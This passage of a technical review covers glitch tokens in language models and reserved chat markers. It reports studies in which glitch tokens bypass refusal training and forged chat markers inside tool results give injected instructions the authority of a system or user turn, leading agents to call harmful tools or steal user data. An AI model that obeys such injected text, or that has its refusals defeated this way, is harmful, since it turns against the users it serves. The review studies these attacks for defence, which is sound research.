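The entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and high when it spreads the probability over many. Computing it for the whole vocabulary would be slow, so GlitchMiner searches locally. From a current token $c$, it takes the 32 tokens with the nearest input vectors and estimates the entropy of each from the gradient at $c$:

$$\hat H(t) = H(c) + \nabla H(c)\cdot(e_t - e_c)$$

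The search measures the entropy of the eight tokens with the highest estimated entropy, then moves to the one with the highest measured value. The estimate works only for nearby vectors, and Wu and colleagues found that a global search detected far fewer glitch tokens.

They compared three methods on ten models, allowing each to test 2,000 tokens. GlitchMiner found 980 glitch tokens on average, Land and Bartolo's ranking 886 and GlitchHunter only 83. GlitchMiner beat Land and Bartolo's ranking on nine of the ten models, but three of them (Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B) account for about four fifths of the total gain. With only 1,000 tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the ranking found 664 glitch tokens and GlitchMiner 568. GlitchHunter's poor result is hard to reconcile with the precision that Li and colleagues reported. This may be partly because Li and colleagues define a glitch much more loosely,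 so some tokens they count as glitches may not count here.

High entropy is also an imperfect sign of a glitch. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT answered with a specific wrong word, "distribute". If a model makes such a mistake confidently, its entropy is low, and a search for high entropy would tend to miss the token.

The broadest tests ask a model to spell a token and give its length as well as repeat it, following Li and colleagues' definition of a glitch token. In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) developed these tasks into GlitchQuiz, a testing framework modelled on how people learn language. They report that it detects more glitch tokens than earlier methods, and they disclosed their findings to nine model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

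The three tasks can also be used to test every token in a vocabulary, and *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten open models. Such a test has no error rate of its own, because its results define which tokens count as glitches. But with three prompts for each of Llama 3.1 8B's 128,256 tokens, it takes 384,768 prompts, about 50 times as many as Land and Bartolo's check of Llama 3 8B.

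### Why the counts disagree

The number of under-trained tokens found in a model depends heavily on the definition. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 in Llama 2 7B. In the chat version, which has the same vocabulary, Wu and colleagues found 532 glitch tokens among the 2,000 they tested, and Zhang and colleagues found 6,425 in the whole vocabulary. Much of the difference comes from how strict the repetition test is. A token to which the model gives a 30% probability easily passes Land and Bartolo's test, but it fails Wu and colleagues' test if the model gives a higher probability to another token, such as the same word without its leading space.

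Land and Bartolo's results for some well-known models are as follows.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed / tested | Confirmed, share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 / 999 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 / 999 | 0.40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 / 639 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 / 2,540 | 0.43% |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 462 / 2,540 | 0.36% |
| Command R | 255,029 | 306 / 5,012 | 0.12% |
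| Command R+ | 255,029 | 75 / 5,012 | 0.03% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 / 5,117 | 1.23% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 / 5,117 | 0.31% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 / 2,966 | 1.62% |
| Jamba v0.1 | 65,536 | 6 / 1,280 | 0.01% |

Most models fall between 0.1% and 1%. These are low estimates, partly because no model can score above 2% and partly because the tool leaves out whole groups of tokens. Jamba has six confirmed tokens, but it also has 1,542 special tokens that its developers never trained. Command R has over 1,400 emoji tokens that are untrained and unreachable.

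The table also suggests that model size affects the count. Gemma 2B has four times as many confirmed tokens as Gemma 7B, and Command R has four times as many as the larger Command R+, although each pair shares a vocabulary. The training data may differ within a pair, but a larger model may also need fewer examples to learn a token. If so, even the strictest behavioural test partly measures the model's ability.

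*GlitchPatch* reports far higher counts. Tang and colleagues also recounted their results under stricter definitions, so readers can see how much each task contributes.

| Model | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,579 | 22,026 (17.2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10,049 (7.8%) | 13,488 | 15,878 (12.4%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21,740 (8.3%) | 29,560 | 36,045 (13.8%) |
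| Gemma 4 E4B | 23,464 (9.0%) | 35,152 | 48,287 (18.4%) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 16,884 (6.8%) | 23,706 | 29,451 (11.9%) |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 17,377 (7.0%) | 24,565 | 31,040 (12.5%) |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 18,444 (7.4%) | 27,144 | 35,261 (14.2%) |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 3,058 (9.6%) | 4,400 | 6,240 (19.5%) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 12,204 (7.9%) | 17,026 | 20,444 (13.2%) |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 11,126 (8.6%) | 15,984 | 20,426 (15.8%) |

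Spelling and counting are poor tests of whether a model knows a token. The model receives each token as an ID, which contains no letters, so it has to learn the spelling from clues in its training text. It can know what a word means and how to use it without knowing how many letters it has. Tang and colleagues also switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode, in which a model could have worked through a word letter by letter.

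Across the ten models, 22% of the flagged tokens fail only the length task, and another 23% pass the repetition task but fail the spelling task. The share of length-only failures ranges from 15% in Llama 3.1 70B to 29% in Mistral 7B. Dropping the length and spelling tasks roughly halves the total. For Llama 3.1 8B, this reduces the count from 22,026 to 11,733, which closes about half the gap with Land and Bartolo's count of 556 for Llama 3 8B. The reduced count is still 21 times theirs.

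Tang and colleagues defend the length task by arguing that the models count characters correctly for at least 80% to 88% of their vocabulary, so the failures must be due to particular tokens. That is probably true, but tokens differ in more than how often they occurred in training. The characters in a long token are harder to count than those in a short one, however common the token is.

Several differences in procedure could explain the remaining gap. *GlitchPatch* tests every entry in the vocabulary, including the special tokens and partial byte sequences that Land and Bartolo's tool handles separately. It asks for repetition once, with no demonstrations, and accepts only an exact match. In Land and Bartolo's tests, models often dropped a leading space after a quotation mark even with normal tokens, which an exact-match rule would count as a failure. The published figures do not show how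 much each difference contributes. Wu and colleagues' stricter rule would give a number in between, since they found 1,164 glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B after testing only 2,000.

Li and colleagues' results also suggest that the looser definition catches well-trained tokens. They flagged 7,895 tokens across seven models and counted how often these occurred in three public datasets of instructions and chats. On average, the flagged tokens made up 2.1% to 3.4% of the text. A few very common tokens could account for most of that share, but tokens that common can hardly be under-trained. The flagged tokens include "doesn", the first part of "doesn't", and the common German verb form "wurden". GPT-4 failed on one token because it refused to repeat an offensive word.

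The lists also differ more between models than they should if missing training text were the main cause. Llama 2 7B and 13B have the same tokenizer, but of the tokens flagged in at least one of their chat models, only a third were flagged in both.

There is good evidence, however, that the token itself causes many repetition failures. Tang and colleagues took the tokens that Llama 3.1 8B had failed to repeat and gave the model the same characters split into other tokens. With the best split chosen for each case, the model repeated 82% of them correctly. Some were probably borderline cases in which any change to the input might have produced a pass, but such cases are unlikely to explain so high a rate.

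Land and Bartolo's 0.1% to 1% is the better estimate of how many tokens a model has hardly seen, though it is a minimum. The 12% to 20% in *GlitchPatch* is an estimate of how many tokens a model cannot reliably copy, spell and measure, and many of those are still usable in a sentence.

### What prompting reveals about closed models

Companies that sell access to a model through an interface normally keep its weights private, which rules out every method that starts from vectors. The remaining option is to guess which tokens might be under-trained and ask the model to copy them. Land and Bartolo framed the task as programming, giving the model a list of strings in a piece of Python code and asking it to put each on its own line unchanged.

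Land and Bartolo found candidate tokens differently for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, and several open models had reused the one behind GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they already had a list of its under-trained tokens. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them. For Anthropic's Claude 2, they had a tokenizer but no related open model, so they looked for long tokens contained in even longer ones, because the shorter ones are likely to be left over from merging. Some of these caused errors in Claude 2.1. None affected the Claude 3 models, which is consistent with remarks in Anthropic's software that the tokenizer had changed.

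Failures of this kind can also reveal which model another was built on. Mistral's "medium" model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which supported earlier signs that Mistral had built it on Llama 2 70B. Mistral's "large" model failed on a different set of strings, typical of Mistral's own open models. It also occasionally answered with special tokens that Mistral later confirmed were part of another model's vocabulary.

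GPT-5 became easier to study when OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, because the two share a tokenizer. Anyone can use the gpt-oss weights to find unusual tokens and then test them on GPT-5. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word that means "people". It had evidently learned something about the token's meaning, but not enough to repeat the token.

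The translation test mentioned earlier shows that a related open model is a good source of candidate tokens but a poor substitute for testing the closed model itself. Each model had four attempts at translating each of 49 Chinese tokens. GPT-5 translated 18 correctly every time and never translated 19 correctly. Claude 4, the control, translated all 49 correctly, so the phrases themselves are not hard to translate. Of the 26 tokens that gpt-oss-120b never translated correctly, GPT-5 also failed every attempt on 15, but it translated five correctly every time.

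A correct translation is evidence that the string was in the training data, because the model receives only an ID and could not work out the meaning from the characters. The models tended to give more correct answers for tokens with more GitHub search hits (a rank correlation of 0.45). These phrases may have entered the training data through GitHub, although a phrase that is common there is probably common elsewhere too. A wrong translation is much weaker evidence that the string was absent, since the long vectors in gpt-oss suggest at least some exposure in training.

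### A false alarm in Claude Opus 5

It is also easy to mistake some other fault for a glitch token in a closed model. *GlitchPatch* lists Claude Opus 5 among the current models in which glitch tokens persist, and cites *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a July 2026 LessWrong post by the user Hruss. The post describes how a short message beginning "see the below", with nothing below it, led the model to write strange and often intimate texts. Some looked like other people's conversations, and Hruss at first suspected the model was leaking users' prompts.

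Hruss soon settled on a different explanation, that the model treated the message as unfinished and continued writing it for the user. When asked where the text had come from, Claude consistently replied that the user had sent it. When a few added words announced a proof or a story, the model also produced one, which would be unlikely if it had failed to understand a token. One commenter called this a problem of "role perception", meaning that the model loses track of who is speaking.

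Other users had mixed success reproducing the behaviour. One saw it in about 70% of attempts. Another failed more than 30 times in Anthropic's chat application but succeeded through the developer interface, where the model runs without the application's instructions. Some found that it stopped working in the application soon afterwards. Hruss reported the same behaviour in the older Opus 4.8.

*I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (2026), a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, tested a closely related fault with 1,369 calls to the model. Opus 5 itself ran the tests and drafted the analysis, and an OpenAI model checked the statistics. Each message was only a scrap of Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, yet Opus 5 often replied with a complete story, essay or log.

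Several results suggest that a faulty token was not the cause. Different Markdown symbols had the same effect, but the HTML code for a horizontal line had none, even though it means the same as a row of dashes. When a message in a document format broke off after the word "post", the model continued from that exact point, extending the word into labels such as "post_id". When ordinary prose broke off mid-word, the model pointed out in all 12 attempts that the message seemed incomplete.

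The strongest evidence comes from changing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) while keeping the message the same. With no system prompt, the model responded to a row of three dashes by writing a document in 7 to 10 of every 12 attempts. When the system prompt explained that the model was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, it did this in none of 24 attempts. Only calling the model a helpful assistant did not help, and with reasoning switched off it still wrote documents in 9 of 12 attempts.

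Mentioning a conversation in the system prompt would not fix an under-trained token. Rows of dashes are also among the most common strings in Markdown files, so the model must have seen them many times. The blog did not test the "see the below" message, but both faults are consistent with Opus 5 reading the tokens correctly and misjudging where the user's turn ended.

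## What glitch tokens do to a model's output and safety

A model's failure to repeat a strange string does little harm in itself, since few users need it to do that. The harm depends on what the model writes instead and how much of its answer relies on the token. Some researchers also report that glitch tokens can make a model answer harmful requests that it should refuse, which is a separate safety concern.

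### How the output goes wrong

Li and colleagues sorted the responses of seven models to 7,895 glitch tokens by symptom, and found that spelling mistakes and random characters were the most common symptoms. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) gives examples from the 685-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3-0324. The model answered "saysay" when asked to repeat "Azalera", the Basque word for area, and "abcabcabcabc" when asked to repeat "ennettuna".

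The same model spelled "ispiele" as "e-x-i-m-p-l-e". The string is the end of "Beispiele", the German word for "examples", so the model seems to have learned roughly what the fragment means but not which letters it contains. GPT-5's answer to the Abkhaz word for "population" was a similar mistake.

Sometimes the repetition does not stop. *GlitchPatch* cites a 2026 bug report from OpenAI's developer forum about an infinite loop in ChatGPT running GPT-6, and treats it as a sign that glitch tokens persist in that model. But language models can get stuck in loops on ordinary text, so a loop alone is weak evidence of a faulty token.

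A fluent wrong answer is harder to notice. For example, when asked about "TheNitrome", text-davinci-003 replied about curry. *GlitchPatch* gives the example of "fortawesome", a string that a programmer could easily run into because the icon library Font Awesome publishes its code under that name. When the prompt contained "fort awesome" with a space, the model described an icon library. Without the space, the string became a single glitch token, and the model described a game about building forts. The error spreads if another program uses such an answer to search a database or write code.

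### When the answer depends on the token

Tang and colleagues measured how often this matters in practice by drawing 2,000 glitch tokens at random from each of five models and giving the models three tasks. The models had to answer a question about something whose name contained the token, copy a sentence of 15 to 25 tokens exactly, and complete code that used the token's string as a variable or function name. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra judged whether the answers to the questions were relevant.

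The models gave relevant answers to 43.7% of the questions, copied 39.5% of the sentences correctly and handled the name correctly in 52.6% of the code. They failed at least one task on 70.7% of the tokens, ranging from 67.4% for Llama 3.1 70B to 74.6% for Gemma 4 E4B. If failures on the three tasks were independent, the share would be about 91%:

$$1 - 0.437 \times 0.395 \times 0.526 \approx 0.91$$

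The failures are therefore concentrated in certain tokens, and almost 30% of the sampled tokens caused none. This fits the earlier finding that the broad definition of a glitch includes many tokens that are still usable in a sentence.

*GlitchPatch* reports no results for normal tokens on these tasks, so some of the failures may reflect difficult tasks or awkward strings. But when Tang and colleagues gave the models the same characters split into other tokens, average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. That removed about two fifths of the failures, so the tokens themselves probably caused at least that many.

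The damage also seems to stay close to the token. In another test, three models read sentences that contained a glitch token and answered questions about the words around it. They were right 89.4% of the time when the token was intact and 89.3% when it was split. Splitting the token had a small effect on the text that followed, reducing the models' prediction error on the next 32 tokens by an average of 3.8%.

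Ordinary prompts seldom depend on glitch tokens. These tokens occurred in 1.9% of the questions in four standard benchmarks, though the share was 7.6% in HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Tang and colleagues were able to split the tokens in 489 of these cases, which changed whether the answer was correct in only seven. The practical risk is mainly in names, product codes and identifiers that the model must reproduce exactly.

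### Incomplete tokens in unfamiliar pairs

A model can fail in the same way on tokens it has seen often but not together. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied such failures in partial byte sequences.

When a token ends partway through a character, the next token has to supply the missing bytes. In training text, usually only a few tokens do this, and the model learns to process those combinations. Another token may also complete a valid character but hardly ever appear in that position. Jang and colleagues call the resulting pair an improbable bigram. The text looks normal to a reader, but the model has to process a character split across two tokens that rarely or never appeared together in training.

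Models often failed to reproduce phrases built from these pairs. When Jang and colleagues split the same phrases into different tokens, the models often succeeded, so the characters were not the problem.

Most searches for glitch tokens would miss these failures. Land and Bartolo's tool sets partial byte sequences aside before it starts prompting, and testing tokens one at a time cannot reveal a fault that requires two. The length of either token's vector would not reveal the fault either, because each token may be well trained alongside the tokens it usually appears with.

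### The claim that glitch tokens defeat refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang and colleagues report that glitch tokens can bypass this training, with unsafe rates averaging 96.36% across the models they evaluated. They also report that the effect transfers between model families and tokenizers and extends to commercial models and moderation systems, which screen requests and answers for harmful content. If a token affects both a model and its moderation system, both safeguards may fail.

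Five of the same researchers also worked on *GlitchPatch*, which tested safety on three models. For each model, the team wrote 1,000 harmful requests, each containing a glitch token drawn at random from all those flagged in that model. GPT-5.6-Terra judged the answers and agreed with two human annotators on 93% of a sample of 100. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of the requests. This is about a quarter of the earlier rate, although *GlitchPatch* describes it as reproducing the earlier findings.

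The choice of tokens could explain much of the gap. A random draw estimates the effect of a typical glitch token, whereas an attacker would keep the ones that work best. Suppose each token succeeded on 23.4% of requests, independently of the others. An attacker who tried twelve on every request would then succeed at least once in 96% of cases:

$$1-(1-0.234)^{12} \approx 0.96$$

This is only an illustration. Real attempts are not independent, because a model refuses some requests more firmly than others, and nothing indicates that the team counted successes this way. The prompts, the models and the judge may also have differed. The abstract of *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* gives the 96.36% without describing any of these or giving the rate for the same requests without a glitch token. From that figure alone, we can tell that the models were unsafe under the attack, but not how much the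 tokens contributed.

*GlitchPatch* does not report that baseline either. The nearest comparison is in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2025). It reports how often each model gave a harmful answer to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, with and without one ordinary character added to the formatting around the request.

| Model | Study | Nothing added | One ordinary character added | Glitch token added |
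|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | Lin and colleagues | 3% | 100% | not tested |
| Falcon 7B | Lin and colleagues | 73% | 84% | not tested |
| Mistral 7B | Lin and colleagues | 21% | 58% | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | Lin and colleagues | 0% | 3% | not tested |
| Qwen2 72B | Lin and colleagues | 0% | 37% | not tested |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | *GlitchPatch* | not reported | not tested | 30.9% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | *GlitchPatch* | not reported | not tested | 22.1% |
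| Llama 3.1 70B | *GlitchPatch* | not reported | not tested | 17.3% |

The baselines range from 0% to 73%, so an unsafe rate is hard to interpret without its baseline. If Mistral 7B's 21% baseline also held in the *GlitchPatch* test, glitch tokens would have raised the unsafe rate there by only about ten percentage points. However, the two studies used different requests and possibly different versions of the model.

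They also judged the answers differently. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. This rule matched manual judgments in 74 of 80 cases, but the team noticed that some characters tended to produce gibberish, which the rule counts as harmful. Glitch tokens often produce random characters, so the rule would probably exaggerate their effect. A judge that reads the whole answer, as in *GlitchPatch*, is better suited to glitch tokens.

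*GlitchPatch* provides better evidence than this comparison between studies. The unsafe rate fell from 23.4% to 6.1% when the models received the glitch token's characters as other tokens. The visible text of each request was the same, so jailbreak wording elsewhere in the prompt cannot explain the drop. The judge's 7% disagreement with the annotators also cannot easily explain a 17-point gap.

We can write $p$ for the unsafe rate and separate the effect of the token from the effect of inserting an odd string:

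$$p_{\text{glitch}} - p_{\text{none}} = (p_{\text{glitch}} - p_{\text{split}}) + (p_{\text{split}} - p_{\text{none}})$$

The first bracket is about 17 points, which is probably a slight underestimate because some tokens had no usable alternative and stayed unchanged. The second bracket is unknown because it requires the missing baseline.

A token that hardly affects answers to questions about the neighbouring words can still affect whether the model refuses a request, because a refusal can depend on the first word or two of the answer. If a small disturbance changes those words, the rest of the answer may change too, even though the model has interpreted the request correctly.

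### Whether under-training is the cause

The *GlitchPatch* test was not designed to isolate under-trained tokens. For Llama 3.1 70B, it drew from 15,878 flagged tokens, whereas Land and Bartolo confirmed only 462 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 70B, which has the same vocabulary. If all 462 were among the flagged tokens, they would account for about 29 of the 1,000 requests. Even if all of those requests led to unsafe answers, they would explain only 2.9 points of the model's 17.3-percentage-point effect. Land and Bartolo's count is a minimum, but the true number would have to be far higher for under-trained tokens to explain most of the effect.

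One explanation for the unsafe answers is that safety training did not cover inputs containing glitch tokens. Developers teach refusals with requests written in ordinary text. If a glitch token produces internal values unlike any that occurred during that training, the model may fail to refuse a harmful request.

Measurements inside the network are consistent with this. Fan and colleagues compared the values that glitch tokens and normal tokens produce in Mistral 7B, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of values would have to move to match the other. The difference grew in the later layers, as Zhang and colleagues had found in Llama 2, and was largest in the feed-forward blocks. The later layers most directly influence the model's next word, so a disturbance there could plausibly affect a refusal. However, the glitch tokens were ones that the model had failed to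 repeat, and the experiment did not test whether these differences led to unsafe answers.

This explanation should also apply more to models where absent tokens keep random vectors of normal magnitude. Where those vectors have shrunk almost to zero, an absent token should barely disturb a refusal.

The other explanation is that almost any disruptive insertion can have the same effect, whether or not the model has learned the token. The experiment by Lin and colleagues supports this, because the characters they added were ordinary. The most likely first words of the answer changed almost completely in the most affected models but stayed nearly the same in Llama 2 and Llama 3, which were hardly affected.

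Lin and colleagues traced the change to what the models had learned from their training text. In a sample of 10,000 web documents, the added character usually came before a number when it was a separate token. Mistral 7B never began its answers with a number without the character, but did so in 97% of cases with it. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model was starting a list instead of a refusal. An untrained token cannot work in quite this way, because the model has learned nothing about what usually follows it. Still, the result shows that an inserted token can defeat a refusal without being under-trained. The models tested are older, and the method requires access to the formatting around the user's message, which users of a normal chat window do not have.

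The transfer between tokenizers that Tang and colleagues report is also evidence for disruption. A glitch token belongs to one vocabulary, and a model with another tokenizer will often split the same string into ordinary tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, splitting strings this way removed most of the unsafe answers. If the string still works on the other model, the reason cannot be an under-trained vector for the original token. This argument is weaker for tokenizers that share many entries, because the same string may be a glitch token in several models.

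Both explanations could be partly right. The drop after splitting suggests that the tokens themselves matter in the three models tested, but ordinary characters also work, which suggests that under-training is not necessary. The evidence lacks a direct comparison between a glitch token and an equally odd string made of well-trained tokens.

A suitable experiment would compare five versions of each harmful request: one with nothing inserted, and one each with an ordinary word, a nonsense string of well-trained tokens, a glitch token, and the glitch token's characters split into ordinary tokens. The requests, insertion position and judge would stay the same. If the nonsense string raised the rate of unsafe responses as much as the glitch token did, disruption would be enough to explain the effect. If only the glitch token raised it, the cause would be how the model represents that token.

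That would still not show that under-training was responsible, since a model can fail to spell a token that appeared millions of times in its training data. Researchers would also need to check whether the unsafe rate is higher for glitch tokens that appeared less often in training. They could do this with OLMo, whose training data is public.

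## Reserved chat markers and the authority they carry

Unlike glitch tokens, which are a hazard because the model has learned too little about them, chat markers are a hazard because the model has learned what they signal. During chat training, a marker appears at every real boundary between turns and hardly anywhere else, so the model learns to treat the text that follows as coming from a particular speaker. Anyone else who can get the same token into a prompt can give their own text that speaker's authority.

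### How a conversation becomes one stream of tokens

A chat application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as system (for the system prompt), user, assistant or tool. The model can only read a single sequence of tokens, so the software flattens the list with a chat template, a short script that comes with the model and writes markers around each message. A user's question might become a marker that opens a turn, the word "user", the question and a marker that closes the turn. The template then opens the assistant's turn, and the model starts writing there.

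Markers let developers train a model to trust some speakers more than others. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to resolve conflicting instructions by ranking their sources, from highest to lowest priority, as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Ranking tool results last makes sense because they often contain text from strangers, such as a web page or an email. When someone hides instructions in such text and the model follows them, security researchers call it prompt injection. The gpt-oss chat format also labels each of the model's messages as reasoning, a tool call or a final answer, and the label indicates whether the user should see the message.

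The weak point is the conversion from text to tokens. The template usually produces one long string that includes the written markers, and the tokenizer then converts all of it. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* documentation explains that the tokenizer isolates added tokens before it applies its ordinary algorithm, so it first replaces each written marker with its reserved ID and then applies the learned merges to the remaining text. Nothing in the string shows whether a marker came from the template or from a web page that the agent has read.

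If the software skips that first lookup, the merges turn the marker's text into ordinary tokens. In Qwen3, the 12-character marker that opens a turn becomes either one reserved token or six ordinary ones. Both decode to the same text, so they look identical in a log.

Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relayed AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's warning about tokenizers that convert typed marker text into reserved IDs. Karpathy compared this to SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. The problem is still nearly universal in open models. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, checked 256 tokenizers from the most downloaded chat models. All of them did this conversion, and 99.6% also did it through the template function that serving software normally calls.

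### What forged markers add to an injection

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) measured how much forged markers help an attacker, testing AI agents on two benchmarks. InjecAgent gives an agent a tool result that contains a harmful instruction and checks whether the agent then calls the attacker's tool. AgentDojo runs complete tasks with many steps. Chang and colleagues injected each instruction once as plain text and once inside the target model's own chat markers.

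Across six open models, the markers raised the average attack success rate from 15.13% to 45.90% on InjecAgent and from 5.18% to 32.05% on AgentDojo. Using markers to format an invented conversation in which the assistant gradually agrees to the request raised the rate to 52.33% on InjecAgent. The same conversation in plain text succeeded only about 8% of the time on average, so persuasion alone does not explain the result.

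The effect varied widely between models. On InjecAgent, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 57.3% for GLM-4.5 but only from 16.5% to 17.7% for Grok-2. Chang and colleagues suggest that Grok-2's rate rose so little because its template separates turns with little more than a light divider. The attacks also disrupted the agents' work for users. On AgentDojo, Kimi-K2 completed 71.5% of users' tasks under the plain-text attack but 35.0% when the injection contained the model's chat markers.

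Some closed models were vulnerable too. When Chang and colleagues used gpt-oss's markers against GPT-4o, the attack's success rate on AgentDojo rose from 6.4% to 40.1%. Outsiders cannot see how OpenAI's servers tokenized those markers, so the text alone may have been enough. In the tests on open models, adding markers changed both the text and the token IDs, so those results also don't show which of the two the models responded to.

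### Separating the ID from the text

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, answered that question by keeping the text fixed. They studied open models on servers whose operators control the tokenizer, and assumed that the attacker controls only the text of a tool result. For each InjecAgent case, they built three prompts that decode to exactly the same bytes:

- **Reserved:** the forged markers reach the model as reserved IDs, which is the default.
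- **Split:** the forged markers reach the model as ordinary tokens.
- **Matched:** the forged markers keep their reserved IDs, but some ordinary words in the tool result are in smaller pieces than usual, so that the prompt has exactly as many tokens as Split.

The Matched prompt is needed because splitting the markers adds between 7 and 33 tokens, and an unusual sequence of tokens can change a model's behaviour by itself. Matched and Split have the same text and the same length, and differ in whether the markers keep their IDs. Zhan and colleagues call the difference in attack success rate (ASR) between them the identity gap:

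$$\Delta = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{Matched}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{Split}}$$

On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the attack succeeded with the default encoding in 98.2% of 400 cases where the injected instruction told the agent to use a harmful tool. The Matched prompts succeeded in 97.8% of cases, so the extra tokens barely reduced the success rate. The Split prompts succeeded in only 39.7%, which makes the identity gap 58 percentage points, or about 230 of the 400 cases. An injection with no markers succeeded in 51.6% of cases, so forged markers made the attack less likely to succeed once the tokenizer had split them.

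InjecAgent also has cases where the attacker tries to steal the user's data. The table gives success rates in percent and gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Attacker's goal | No markers | Split | Matched | Reserved | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Data theft | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
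| GLM-4.5 | Data theft | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data theft | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data theft | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |

Every gap except the last was statistically significant in every repeated run. Zhan and colleagues also checked whether the attack fails only because Split disturbs the text at the marker. They moved the extra tokens in Matched to just before or after the marker. This made a substantial difference only for Llama 3.1, where placing them after the marker reduced the direct-harm gap to 44 points.

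### Why Qwen3-8B behaves differently

In Qwen3-8B, the markers' effect comes mostly from their text. The direct-harm attack succeeded 75.3% of the time with split markers, compared with 20.4% with no markers. Capitalising the first letter of each split marker, which kept the number of tokens the same, lowered the success rate by 39 percentage points. The same change moved the rate by less than 10 points in every other model tested.

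Qwen3-8B seems to infer from the text that a new turn has begun. When Zhan and colleagues switched off the reasoning it normally writes before acting, the attack's success rate with split markers fell to 35.8%, while the rate with reserved IDs rose slightly, and the identity gap grew from 8 to 50 points. In the cases where the attack now failed, the model mostly called no tool at all instead of returning to the user's task.

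The small gap in Qwen3-8B also depends on how the attacker words the forged turns. Two other wordings gave gaps of about 0 and 19 points in that model, and 55 and 62 points in Llama 3.1, close to the original 58.

The gaps are smaller on AgentDojo's longer tasks, at 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. Attacks succeed less often there to begin with, which limits the possible gap. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, splitting the markers reduced the success rate for Llama 3.1 from 19.1% to 6.7%. That removes about 65% of the successful attacks, compared with about 60% on InjecAgent, so the reserved IDs have a similar relative effect in both cases.

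### The vector that carries the authority

To test whether the input vector behind a marker's ID explains the effect, Zhan and colleagues kept the token sequence unchanged and replaced only the vector at each forged marker. The table gives the resulting success rates on 510 direct-harm cases.

| Vector at the marker's position | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own | 98.2% | 84.1% |
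| Another reserved token's | 96.1% | 86.9% |
| The most similar ordinary token's | 98.4% | 78.2% |
| The average of the marker's ordinary pieces | 58.4% | 76.9% |
| For comparison: marker split into ordinary tokens | 39.8% | 78.2% |

The attack does not need the exact marker. In both models, another reserved token's vector worked about as well. In Llama 3.1 that token normally marks calls to built-in tools, and in Qwen3-8B it marks the end of a text. Zhan and colleagues chose these two tokens because their vectors had clearly been trained, so it is unknown whether an untrained spare token would also work.

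In Llama 3.1, an ordinary token's vector restored the whole attack, which is harder to explain. If the authority comes from training at turn boundaries, an ordinary token's vector should not have it. The vector may be similar enough to the marker's that the model treats the two alike. Or Llama 3.1 may react to many single vectors that look out of place in that position, although the average of the marker's pieces was much less effective. Testing the vectors of randomly chosen ordinary tokens would help decide between these explanations.

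The Qwen3-8B result is inconclusive because the model's gap in this experiment was less than 5 points. Its ordinary tokens are also poor substitutes for the marker, since even the most similar one has a cosine similarity of only about 0.07 to it.

### How instruction tuning creates it

If the markers get their authority from real turn boundaries, that authority should appear or grow during instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into a chat model. Zhan and colleagues tested this on three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models.

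Base models do not end their turns properly, so counting their tool calls would not give a fair comparison. Zhan and colleagues instead wrote the beginning of a tool call for each model and compared the model's scores for the attacker's tool and the user's tool. They calculated how much the attacker's tool's score rose relative to the user's tool's score when the forged markers had their reserved IDs. An increase of $\Delta$ multiplies the odds of the attacker's tool against the user's tool by $e^{\Delta}$.

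| Model | Increase, base | Increase, instruction-tuned | Odds multiplied by, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.15 | 7.82 | about 2,500 |
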